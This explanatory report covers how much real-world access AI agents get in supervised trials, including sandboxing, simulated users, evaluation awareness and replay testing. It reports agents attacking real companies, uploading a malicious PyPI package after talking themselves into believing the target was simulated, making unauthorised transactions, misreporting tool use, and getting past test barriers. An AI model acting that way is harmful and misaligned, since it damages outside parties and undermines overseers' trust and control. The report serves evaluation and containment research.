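# How Much Real-World Access AI Agents Should Have in Supervised Trials

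## What a supervised trial is and what counts as access

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act over many steps towards a goal. Depending on the tools, it can run code, send email, pay invoices or steer a vehicle. A supervised trial is a time-limited run of an agent, watched by people who can stop it. A developer, a customer or an outside tester holds the trial to learn how the agent behaves before it goes into ordinary use. The organisers have to choose how much real-world access to give the agent during the trial. They may learn nothing about ordinary use if they allow too little, but with too much access, a mistake can affect people who never agreed to take part.

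That choice became a public dispute in the summer of 2026, after agents under test had acted against outside organisations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) for a broader conversation about how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to pre-release tests against the risks it introduces. This departed from usual practice, since technology firms had for a generation kept their test environments off the internet so that malware samples and unfinished apps could not do damage elsewhere, as Insurance Journal reported in *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). The choice is difficult partly because "online or offline" describes access poorly and trials with different purposes need different kinds of access.

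### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set working criteria without settling the definition. Among other criteria, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and be able to choose its tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The difference matters little for trials, since both definitions cover systems that can change something outside the conversation.

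A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into action. Suppose a customer asks an agent why a parcel is late. The scaffold passes the request to the model with a list of tools and the parameters each one takes. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three things the model must then get right: whether the task needs a tool, which tool to use, and what values to fill in. The model might write a call to a parcel-tracking tool with an order number. The scaffold reads that call, sends the query to the courier's system and returns the answer to the model as new text, and the model writes its next call. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or somebody stops it.

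Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a scaffold with only a keyboard and mouse lets the agent do, in principle, everything a remote worker can do. Because tool calls pass through the scaffold, an operator can refuse, delay or record them there. Code execution weakens this control considerably, because one approved call may run a program that takes any number of further actions.

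Developers usually confine an agent's code to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent's actions take effect. In computer security, the word means a restriction on what an untrusted program may do and which resources it may use. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) notes that AI researchers also use the word for simulators, digital twins and supervised trials, and that the shared name gives a reviewer little basis for judging the evidence. The computer security sense is more useful because it distinguishes the environment an agent runs in from the study being conducted. Some sandboxes have outbound access, meaning any network path to systems outside the sandbox.

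### Between a benchmark and ordinary use

A benchmark run gives an agent a fixed set of tasks and scores the results by a fixed rule. Testers can repeat it freely, and nobody needs the completed work. In ordinary deployment, people want the work done, and whatever the operator learns about the agent is a by-product.

Anthropic's figures from early 2026 give an idea of how an agent's tested ability differs from the way it is used. METR, an independent evaluator, had given Claude Opus 4.5 an estimated 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran beyond roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the numbers are not directly comparable, since METR measured how difficult the tasks were, while Anthropic measured how long the agent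 ran. It also notes that METR's tests involved no human interaction or real consequences, whereas in use Claude pauses to ask questions and people interrupt it.

A supervised trial can capture those pauses and interruptions while somebody still limits the damage. Singh and colleagues place the supervised field trial after benchmarks, simulation and tests with real hardware, and before continuous monitoring of a system in use. In their scheme, it exposes an agent to real operating conditions under restricted authority and produces records of interventions and incidents, but it carries risks of direct harm and privacy violations. A watched run against imitation systems is also a supervised trial, with narrower access. Both kinds differ from deployment because they have a time limit and are meant to teach something, so a "pilot" with no end date and no question to answer is not a trial.

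### Five dimensions of access

An agent's access has five dimensions: reach, authority (what it may do with what it can reach), volume (how much it may do), duration together with stored state, and reversibility.

Reach is the set of systems the agent can contact. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, cloud tasks in Codex, the company's programming agent, have the internet switched off by default, but a user can set an allowlist (a list of the only permitted destinations), start from a preset list of sites that programmers commonly need, or permit every domain. Even when the internet is off for the agent, the scripts that prepare its environment run with full internet access before it takes over. A list of addresses also doesn't fully describe reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, since the agent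 can use every function available at that address. An operator who allows a code-hosting site for downloads may have allowed uploads as well.

Authority is whether the agent may read, draft or act in a system it can reach. OpenAI lets users restrict Codex to web requests that fetch information, blocking those that submit, change or delete it. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can open a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. Operators set authority separately from reach, and either can be too broad. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in four other countries, gives two examples of excessive permissions. A calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings has too much reach, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox has too much reach and too much authority. Even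 an agent with read-only authority can leak private data, because a request to fetch a page can carry that data in the page's address.

Volume covers money, messages and calls to other systems, and limiting it bounds the loss when the other limits fail. An agent that may pay refunds of up to $20 each, with no limit on their number, can lose any amount. With a limit of $200 a day, it can lose at most $1,400 in a one-week trial. Calls need a limit as well. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical group of agents that keep replanning and handing unclear subtasks to each other until the traffic strains the system they run on.

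The duration of an agent's access includes anything that persists after the session ends. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat product, the files disappear when the session ends. Other agents keep notes, folders or scheduled jobs between sessions, and Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction hidden in such material loads again each time the agent starts. Permissions can also persist. If a system checks them only at start-up, an attacker may exploit an approval that should have expired.

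Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action and what undoing it would take. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets toolmakers label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside parties. The protocol treats an unlabeled tool as risky on all four counts. The labels are only hints, and a dishonest toolmaker can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that 0.8%, or about eight in 1,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, while 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The company could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, so the 0.8% is a rough estimate.

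The dimensions also interact. The software developer Simon Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outwards. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. As the Model Context Protocol maintainers note, the risk of an email search tool therefore depends on which other tools the session contains.

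Take one agent, built to handle complaints about late parcels at an online shop, and put it in four invented settings.

| | Rehearsal | Drafting desk | Limited live trial | Back office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reach | A copy of last month's orders | The same copy, plus couriers' tracking pages | Tracking pages, customers' inboxes, refund system | Live order database on the internal network |
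| Authority | Read and write within the copy | Read; draft replies for a person to send | Send replies and pay refunds | Read, write and delete |
| Volume | No limit | 200 page requests a day | 20 emails and $200 in refunds a day | No limit |
| Duration and stored state | One hour, then wiped | One day, then wiped | One week, notes kept | No end date, notes kept |
| Reversibility | Complete | Nearly complete | Refunds in part, emails not at all | Depends on the backups |

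Classifying the setups by whether the agent has internet access groups the drafting desk with the live trial, and the rehearsal with the back office. But the agent could do the shop the most harm in the back office, which is offline, while the drafting desk, which is online, is nearly harmless.

Scope, unlike access, is the set of targets and actions that a trial's instructions permit. For example, telling the agent to email only test customers sets the scope. Limiting its access would require something like a mail server that delivers only to those customers. When access is wider than scope, the organisers rely on having written clear instructions and on the agent following them. One of the simple fixes Anthropic considered in July 2026 was to state plainly which systems are in and out of scope. But the company's engineers say elsewhere that instructions and training shape what an agent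 tends to do without changing what it is able to do.

### Three purposes, three kinds of access

Testers may want to measure the most a model can do, learn what it tends to do, or check that a product works reliably. The same agent can look very different depending on which of these they want. Suppose it completes a task in 70% of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. Mohammadi and colleagues list this measure as pass@k, and it matters when an attacker needs to get in only once. A shop that wants every refund handled correctly would care about their stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that every attempt succeeds. For five attempts, that is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

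Roughly, a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. A model may therefore fail a test because it lacks the capability or because something got in its way, such as a missing tool, a small budget or a filter that blocked the attempt. Testers who want to measure the most a model can do remove as many obstacles as they can and allow many attempts.

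Testers often work with reduced safeguards, meaning they switch off filters that ship with the public product. Anthropic runs its capability tests this way to "measure what the underlying model can do". With the filters on, a low score might reflect only the filters, and would be little evidence of what someone could do after getting around them. In the tests Anthropic described in July, the models kept their safety training but ran without classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) or the usual monitoring. The company sometimes also uses "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety training as well as these safeguards.

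A propensity is what a model tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains. A stronger propensity is not always better, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives each test item a lower and an upper bound. For example, an agent shows too little caution if it never asks permission and too much if it asks before every click.

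Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for watching it. A questionnaire gives the model a short description and a few possible answers, whereas a working agent has to piece the situation together from emails, files and chat messages, and can respond in many more ways. They concede that their evidence is preliminary. If they are right, a trial of an agent's propensities must give it broad access and enough apparent authority to take the wrong step, because its restraint tells us little if it had no chance to misbehave. The step does not always have to take effect, since the scaffold can record an attempted payment and then block it.

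Reliability is a property of the whole product, so a reliability trial should use the permissions and safeguards that customers will get. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, narrowly defined as limited harm when something fails. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, compute the success rate *p*, and score the task (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. They exclude it from the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise look reliable. Across 15 models and two benchmarks,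 they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, so a good capability result cannot replace a reliability test.

Measurements like these require repeating a test under identical conditions, which live systems rarely allow. For example, once a customer has received a refund, the same case can't be tested again. For agents that act on outside systems or keep memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the list of things to test. Testing it requires a trial in which some actions go wrong and someone tries to repair them.

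Internet access is most disputed in capability tests, which measure the most a model can do. Testers can keep the filters and cap the volume in a reliability trial, but in a capability test they remove the filters and have reason to avoid caps. Anthropic accepts that running without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI testing company Irregular, told Insurance Journal that measuring a model's capabilities means getting it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggest that testers may have to give some models a controlled connection to lifelike online settings, and even to the internet itself. That connection could also let a model reach systems and people outside the test. Whether it is worth the risk depends on how much testers would miss by using a good imitation of the internet instead.

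## Realism: why a simulated trial can mislead

A trial is realistic to the extent that its environment and the agent's configuration match the conditions the testers want to make predictions about. The environment includes the data the agent works on, the people and programs it deals with, the faults it runs into, and whether its actions have consequences. The configuration is realistic when the agent has the same prompt, filters and tools that the finished product will have.

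A trial can have a real environment without a real configuration, or the reverse. If the online shop lets its parcel agent answer real customers using a draft prompt that leaves out the refund rules, only the environment is real. Running the finished product on made-up complaints would make only the configuration real. The cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in July 2026 had a path to the real internet but used models without their usual classifiers, so the environment was closer to ordinary use than the configuration was.

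Configuration alone can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in workplace applications such as email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran each model with and without its confirmation policy, the default instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. Across all kinds of unwanted outcome, Sol's rate was 5.5 times GPT-6 Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. A tester who left the policy out would have misjudged both the product and the gap between the models. Correcting that mistake would have required adding the policy, which puts no one at risk, rather than giving the models access to real systems.

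### The argument for real access

The case for letting an agent touch real systems is that a trial should predict how the agent will behave in use. An agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings, and the surroundings in a simulation differ from those in use, so on this argument a trial needs some real access.

The claim that a trial should predict behaviour in use fits reliability trials and most propensity trials, but it fits stress tests poorly. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests are useful because they cover situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Sometimes there is no ordinary use to compare a test with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026)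 that many of the risks it looks for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models.

Few people would dispute that behaviour depends on surroundings, and the confirmation policy shows how much a page of instructions can change it. Every simulation differs from real surroundings, so pointing out that difference proves little without more detail. The difference justifies real-world access only if it is large enough to change what the testers would decide and they have no safer way to remove it.

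### Simulated customers and real people

The best measurements of the difference between simulated and real conditions come from tests with customers. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, puts the agent to work for a mock airline or shop. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent, the mock databases and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the language models that played the customer, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

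The simulated customers were too helpful. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the 31 models tested. GPT-4o was also polite more often, in 49% of its messages compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers tended to start with a name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person might give only a first name and mention a return. They also used less accusatory language when they didn't get what they wanted. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people or play roles than it did with real people, but the researchers attribute this to the models following instructions poorly rather than imitating people better.

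Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 of the shop tasks into six levels by how many times in five runs an agent had completed them with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States instead of the simulator, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed before, but only 39.0% of those it had completed three times in five. Its average across the six levels was 45.2% with the participants and, as the sorting implies, 50% with the simulator. The averages differed by only about five points, even though the simulator's rate was about 31 points too low at the first of these levels and 21 points too high at the second. Some of the error on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, since five failures do not show that a task is impossible with a simulated customer.

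The average also hid differences between customers. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks when the customer spoke Standard American English and 39.4% when the customer spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the latter comes from only 22 participants. A test with one simulated customer cannot reveal these differences. Its result also depends on which model simulates the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated customer, on the full set of shop tasks, the same agent's score went from 67.0% to 75.9%.

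Automatic scoring is another source of error. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations the program had marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it had passed were failures or only partly successful. Known faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring may explain some of the disagreement.

These gaps are large enough to change a decision about whether an agent is ready. Yet neither study gave the agent access to a real shop. Recruits played the customers, and the orders were invented. An organiser can therefore make the customers much more realistic by recruiting people who agree to take part, without exposing anybody else. Nobody in either study had their own money or parcel at stake, so the results do not show how much the recruits differ from real customers.

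Improving the simulator instead is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found, its overall resemblance to people on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people.

### Models that recognise a test

A simulation can also mislead because the agent notices it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, together with any change in behaviour that follows. Needham, Edkins and colleagues made an early systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showing nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asking which were tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best scores as 0.83 overall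 and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test transcript and one real one at random, the model has an 83% chance of rating the test as more test-like. Guessing would score 0.5. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, several of them newer, and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the transcripts and questions differ. A transcript's style also affects the scores. In one experiment, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings.

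Asking a model whether it is being evaluated measures whether it can tell, but the model may not consider the question unprompted. Apollo Research, an independent safety tester, looked at what models wrote in their reasoning without being asked. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same high setting. Given this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

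Apollo had met this problem before. In 2025 it could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates (Fortune, 2025). With Claude Opus 4.6, it cited this awareness as a reason it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment, as Ivanov noted in a forum post. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its own tests, but considers it likely that they were sometimes aware without writing so.

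Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The strongest evidence that they do comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened the patterns associated with awareness of a test and found that safety-related behaviour shifted, by amounts and in directions that varied between models. Editing a model's written reasoning gives less consistent results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found small effects at most on the answers of models with publicly downloadable weights.

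These findings can all be true, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that six measures of awareness in open models hardly agreed with one another, although detecting a test measurably affected safety. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that studies also associate spontaneous remarks about testing with more refusals and inflated safety scores. That association is weaker evidence than the interventions, since an extreme request could prompt both the remark and the refusal.

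Testers cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by marking down every good result. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because it expects a simulated action to have no consequences. AISI faced this ambiguity when it gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced the results of every tool call. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get harmful code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions prohibited internet use, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.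 If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems. AISI did not yet know whether this was the case and was running further experiments.

The reverse error, taking the real world for a test, is more dangerous because the consequences are real. Claude models mistook real systems for simulated ones in incidents during cybersecurity tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations, and it called 5.38% of them evaluations. Many of these came from users who were trying the model out or wanted help with schoolwork. The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test without prompting in only 0.018% of real conversations. The Astra card reports that agents' reasoning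 showed awareness of an evaluation in 0.76% of 54,218 real programming tasks for OpenAI's staff.

Even with real access, an agent may not behave as it would in ordinary use. A supervised trial may involve a new account, a small budget and an odd assignment, which could make it look like a test. An agent that concludes it is being tested may be careless with a real customer.

### Replaying recorded work

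Testers can get much of the realism of ordinary use without live access by replaying records of past use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recorded conversations with an older model, removes that model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then count misbehaviour in the new replies, which no user receives. After release, the company applies the same graders to real traffic and compares the misbehaviour rates with its forecasts.

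Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replays as evaluations, close to the 5.38% for real conversations, but it classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations.

The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or about 7. The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. In 13 cases, a rate changed by at least half and both methods gave a forecast. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

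For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate of misbehaviour would stay as it was under the previous model worked nearly as well as replay. The researchers had expected replay to do better. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on average. Its advantage was in rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it was closer in eight of 11 cases. Testers do not know in advance which rates will change that much, so they cannot tell which of replay's forecasts to rely on.

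The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a web search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations, so that only the test environment differed from real use. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect copy of the environment, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that differed from the product's own, and they have since fixed it. Few studies come as close to comparing mock services with live ones. The errors here came more from how OpenAI ran the model and its tools than from out-of-date conversations.

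Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tool calls depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues note that rebuilding everything as it was may be impossible, but that running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. They had another language model simulate the result of each tool call. To keep it accurate, they gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier calls and their results, and read-only access to live network services, so even this simulation had some real-world access. A judge model then tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

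OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 54,218 recorded programming tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, about 13 times the rate in the original work. OpenAI gives less weight to this difference in rates because several different models had produced the original work. It prefers a test like the one above, in which the judge mistook Astra's replay for the real run 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The ranking of the two models therefore looks more reliable than the estimate of how often Astra will misbehave in real work.

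Outside testers rarely have a company's private records, but public ones can partly replace them. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI has not tested whether public records would work as well for agents.

Replay has limits that more data will not remove. OpenAI replays one reply at a time, so the method does not show how a user would respond to that reply. Old records contain nothing about tools that were introduced later. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure misbehaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) survey AI that helps to run online services. They rank replay above artificial benchmarks because its cases are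 realistic, but note that it keeps the benefit of hindsight. If an agent restarts a different server from the one that engineers restarted at the time, the records cannot show whether service would have recovered. In their ranking, only a controlled comparison on live systems establishes an outcome. Of the 22 systems they examined, two had authority to change anything, and neither had been through such a comparison.

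Testers therefore need live access with authority to act mainly when they want to know what happens after the agent acts, such as whether a customer accepts a refund or a courier's system rejects a claim. They can study most of what leads up to the action with recorded cases, recruited customers and read-only connections.

### What live trials lose

Live trials also lack the repeatability needed to measure reliability. In a replay, testers can give two agents exactly the same complaint, and can run it again after changing one line of the prompt. If a live agent fails because the courier's website was down for a minute, testers can reproduce that outage only in a replay, using the record of the trial.

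Live conditions also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the prompt may account for part of this. A shop that tries its old agent in May and its new one in June could mistake a change in the customers for a change in the agent. It can avoid this by running both agents in the same week and assigning customers to them at random. The two agents still face different complaints, so the shop needs many more complaints to detect a given difference than it would if both agents handled the same ones. If it records that week's complaints, with the customers' permission, it can use them to test the next version before any customer deals with it.

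## Containment: how test environments are sealed and how the seals failed

Containment means the technical barriers that keep a trial's effects inside it, whatever the agent tries. A sound barrier works even if the agent ignores its instructions or a person watching notices trouble too late. In 2026, agents under test at Anthropic and OpenAI reached other organisations from environments that both companies had thought were sealed. The internet connection in Anthropic's tests was open by mistake, while the agents at OpenAI got past a barrier.

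### Where the model runs and where its actions run

A model can run on a different computer from the one where its actions are carried out. UK AISI built its testing software, Inspect, around this separation, as *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes. Inspect acts as the scaffold, running outside the sandbox and sending in each command the model requests, so the model itself never enters the sandbox. However, this makes Inspect a possible way out of the sandbox, and AISI is considering how to protect it from agents that might attack it from inside.

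The toolkit classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation protects the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems the agent can contact. A sandbox can be strong on one axis and weak on another. For example, an agent with strong host isolation and an open internet connection may be unable to damage its host but still able to attack other systems it can reach online.

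Host isolation depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory, files and devices. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that containers (a common, lightweight kind of sandbox) share the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own. A flaw in a shared kernel can let a program escape from a container into the host. A program in a virtual machine would also have to get past the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. AISI's toolkit supports both, and offers virtual machines for high-risk tests.

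In Hawk, METR's testing platform built on Inspect, a sandbox can by default contact only the other machines in the same test and the service that looks up their addresses, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. A trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the calls to the model. The sandbox never holds the key that authorises and pays for those calls, so an agent that took over the whole sandbox could not steal it. Hawk rejects any configuration that includes such a key.

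METR also lists gaps in these settings. At the standard level, many sandboxes do not have their own kernel unless the tester requests one, and METR warns users not to assume that they do. The strict level usually permits only requests that fetch information. This prevents most uploads to permitted destinations, but an agent can still leak data by including it in the address of a request.

### An outer boundary and an independent check

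Some tests check whether an agent will try to break out, so the inner barrier must be one whose failure testers can tolerate. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) points out that an agent, unlike ordinary software, changes its approach during a test. If the intended route fails, it plans again and tries other tools, and may then find a connection to the real internet useful.

Lu proposes nested containment, in which the sandbox sits inside a second boundary with its own enforcement. Monitoring, records and controls sit between the two boundaries, out of the agent's reach. Testers can also put an imitation of an outside system there to watch what an agent does with it after leaving the sandbox. They stop the run if the agent threatens the outer boundary or reaches a limit they set beforehand, or if they can no longer monitor it properly.

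The testers also need to know that the outer boundary works. In Lu's design, an independent verifier checks each control by its effect. For a control that should block the public internet, for instance, the verifier checks a separately collected record of network traffic to see whether a test connection got through. Neither the agent nor the control can alter that record. The verifier repeats the check whenever a change to the environment might affect the control. Lu argues that such checks can remain feasible as agents improve, because blocking a connection does not require understanding the agent's plan, though this is not true of every safety property.

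Lu proposes a design but reports no experiment, and the design's benefit depends on the two boundaries failing independently. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each boundary and the failures are independent, it has a 0.01% chance of getting past both. But if both boundaries rely on the same software, one flaw may open them together, and the chance could be close to 1%.

### Anthropic's incidents: a statement without a barrier

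In the tests that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Each prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines it used were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

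Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs and three models. The models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. The fictional company shared its name with a real company, which Claude attacked, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

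Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, hoping the fictional company would install it. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour later. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which Claude used to get into that company's database.

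An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). The models had reason to think everything they found was part of the exercise. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own, which the company found mildly encouraging.

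A longer assessment that Anthropic published in September revised this account. The first search had missed some transcripts, including a fourth incident from January 2026 that brought the total to seven runs. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

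### What the re-runs showed

In September, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. The company also said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

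To test for bias, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

The researchers also replayed the incidents from chosen points with altered evidence. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before the change. When a line stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never used the original route, but in 22% of replays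 it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission rather than evidence that the target was real. It took some action against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays, and in 67% when it saw a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

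The research model's decision to stop was less encouraging than it had looked. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the instructions gave it a way to end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

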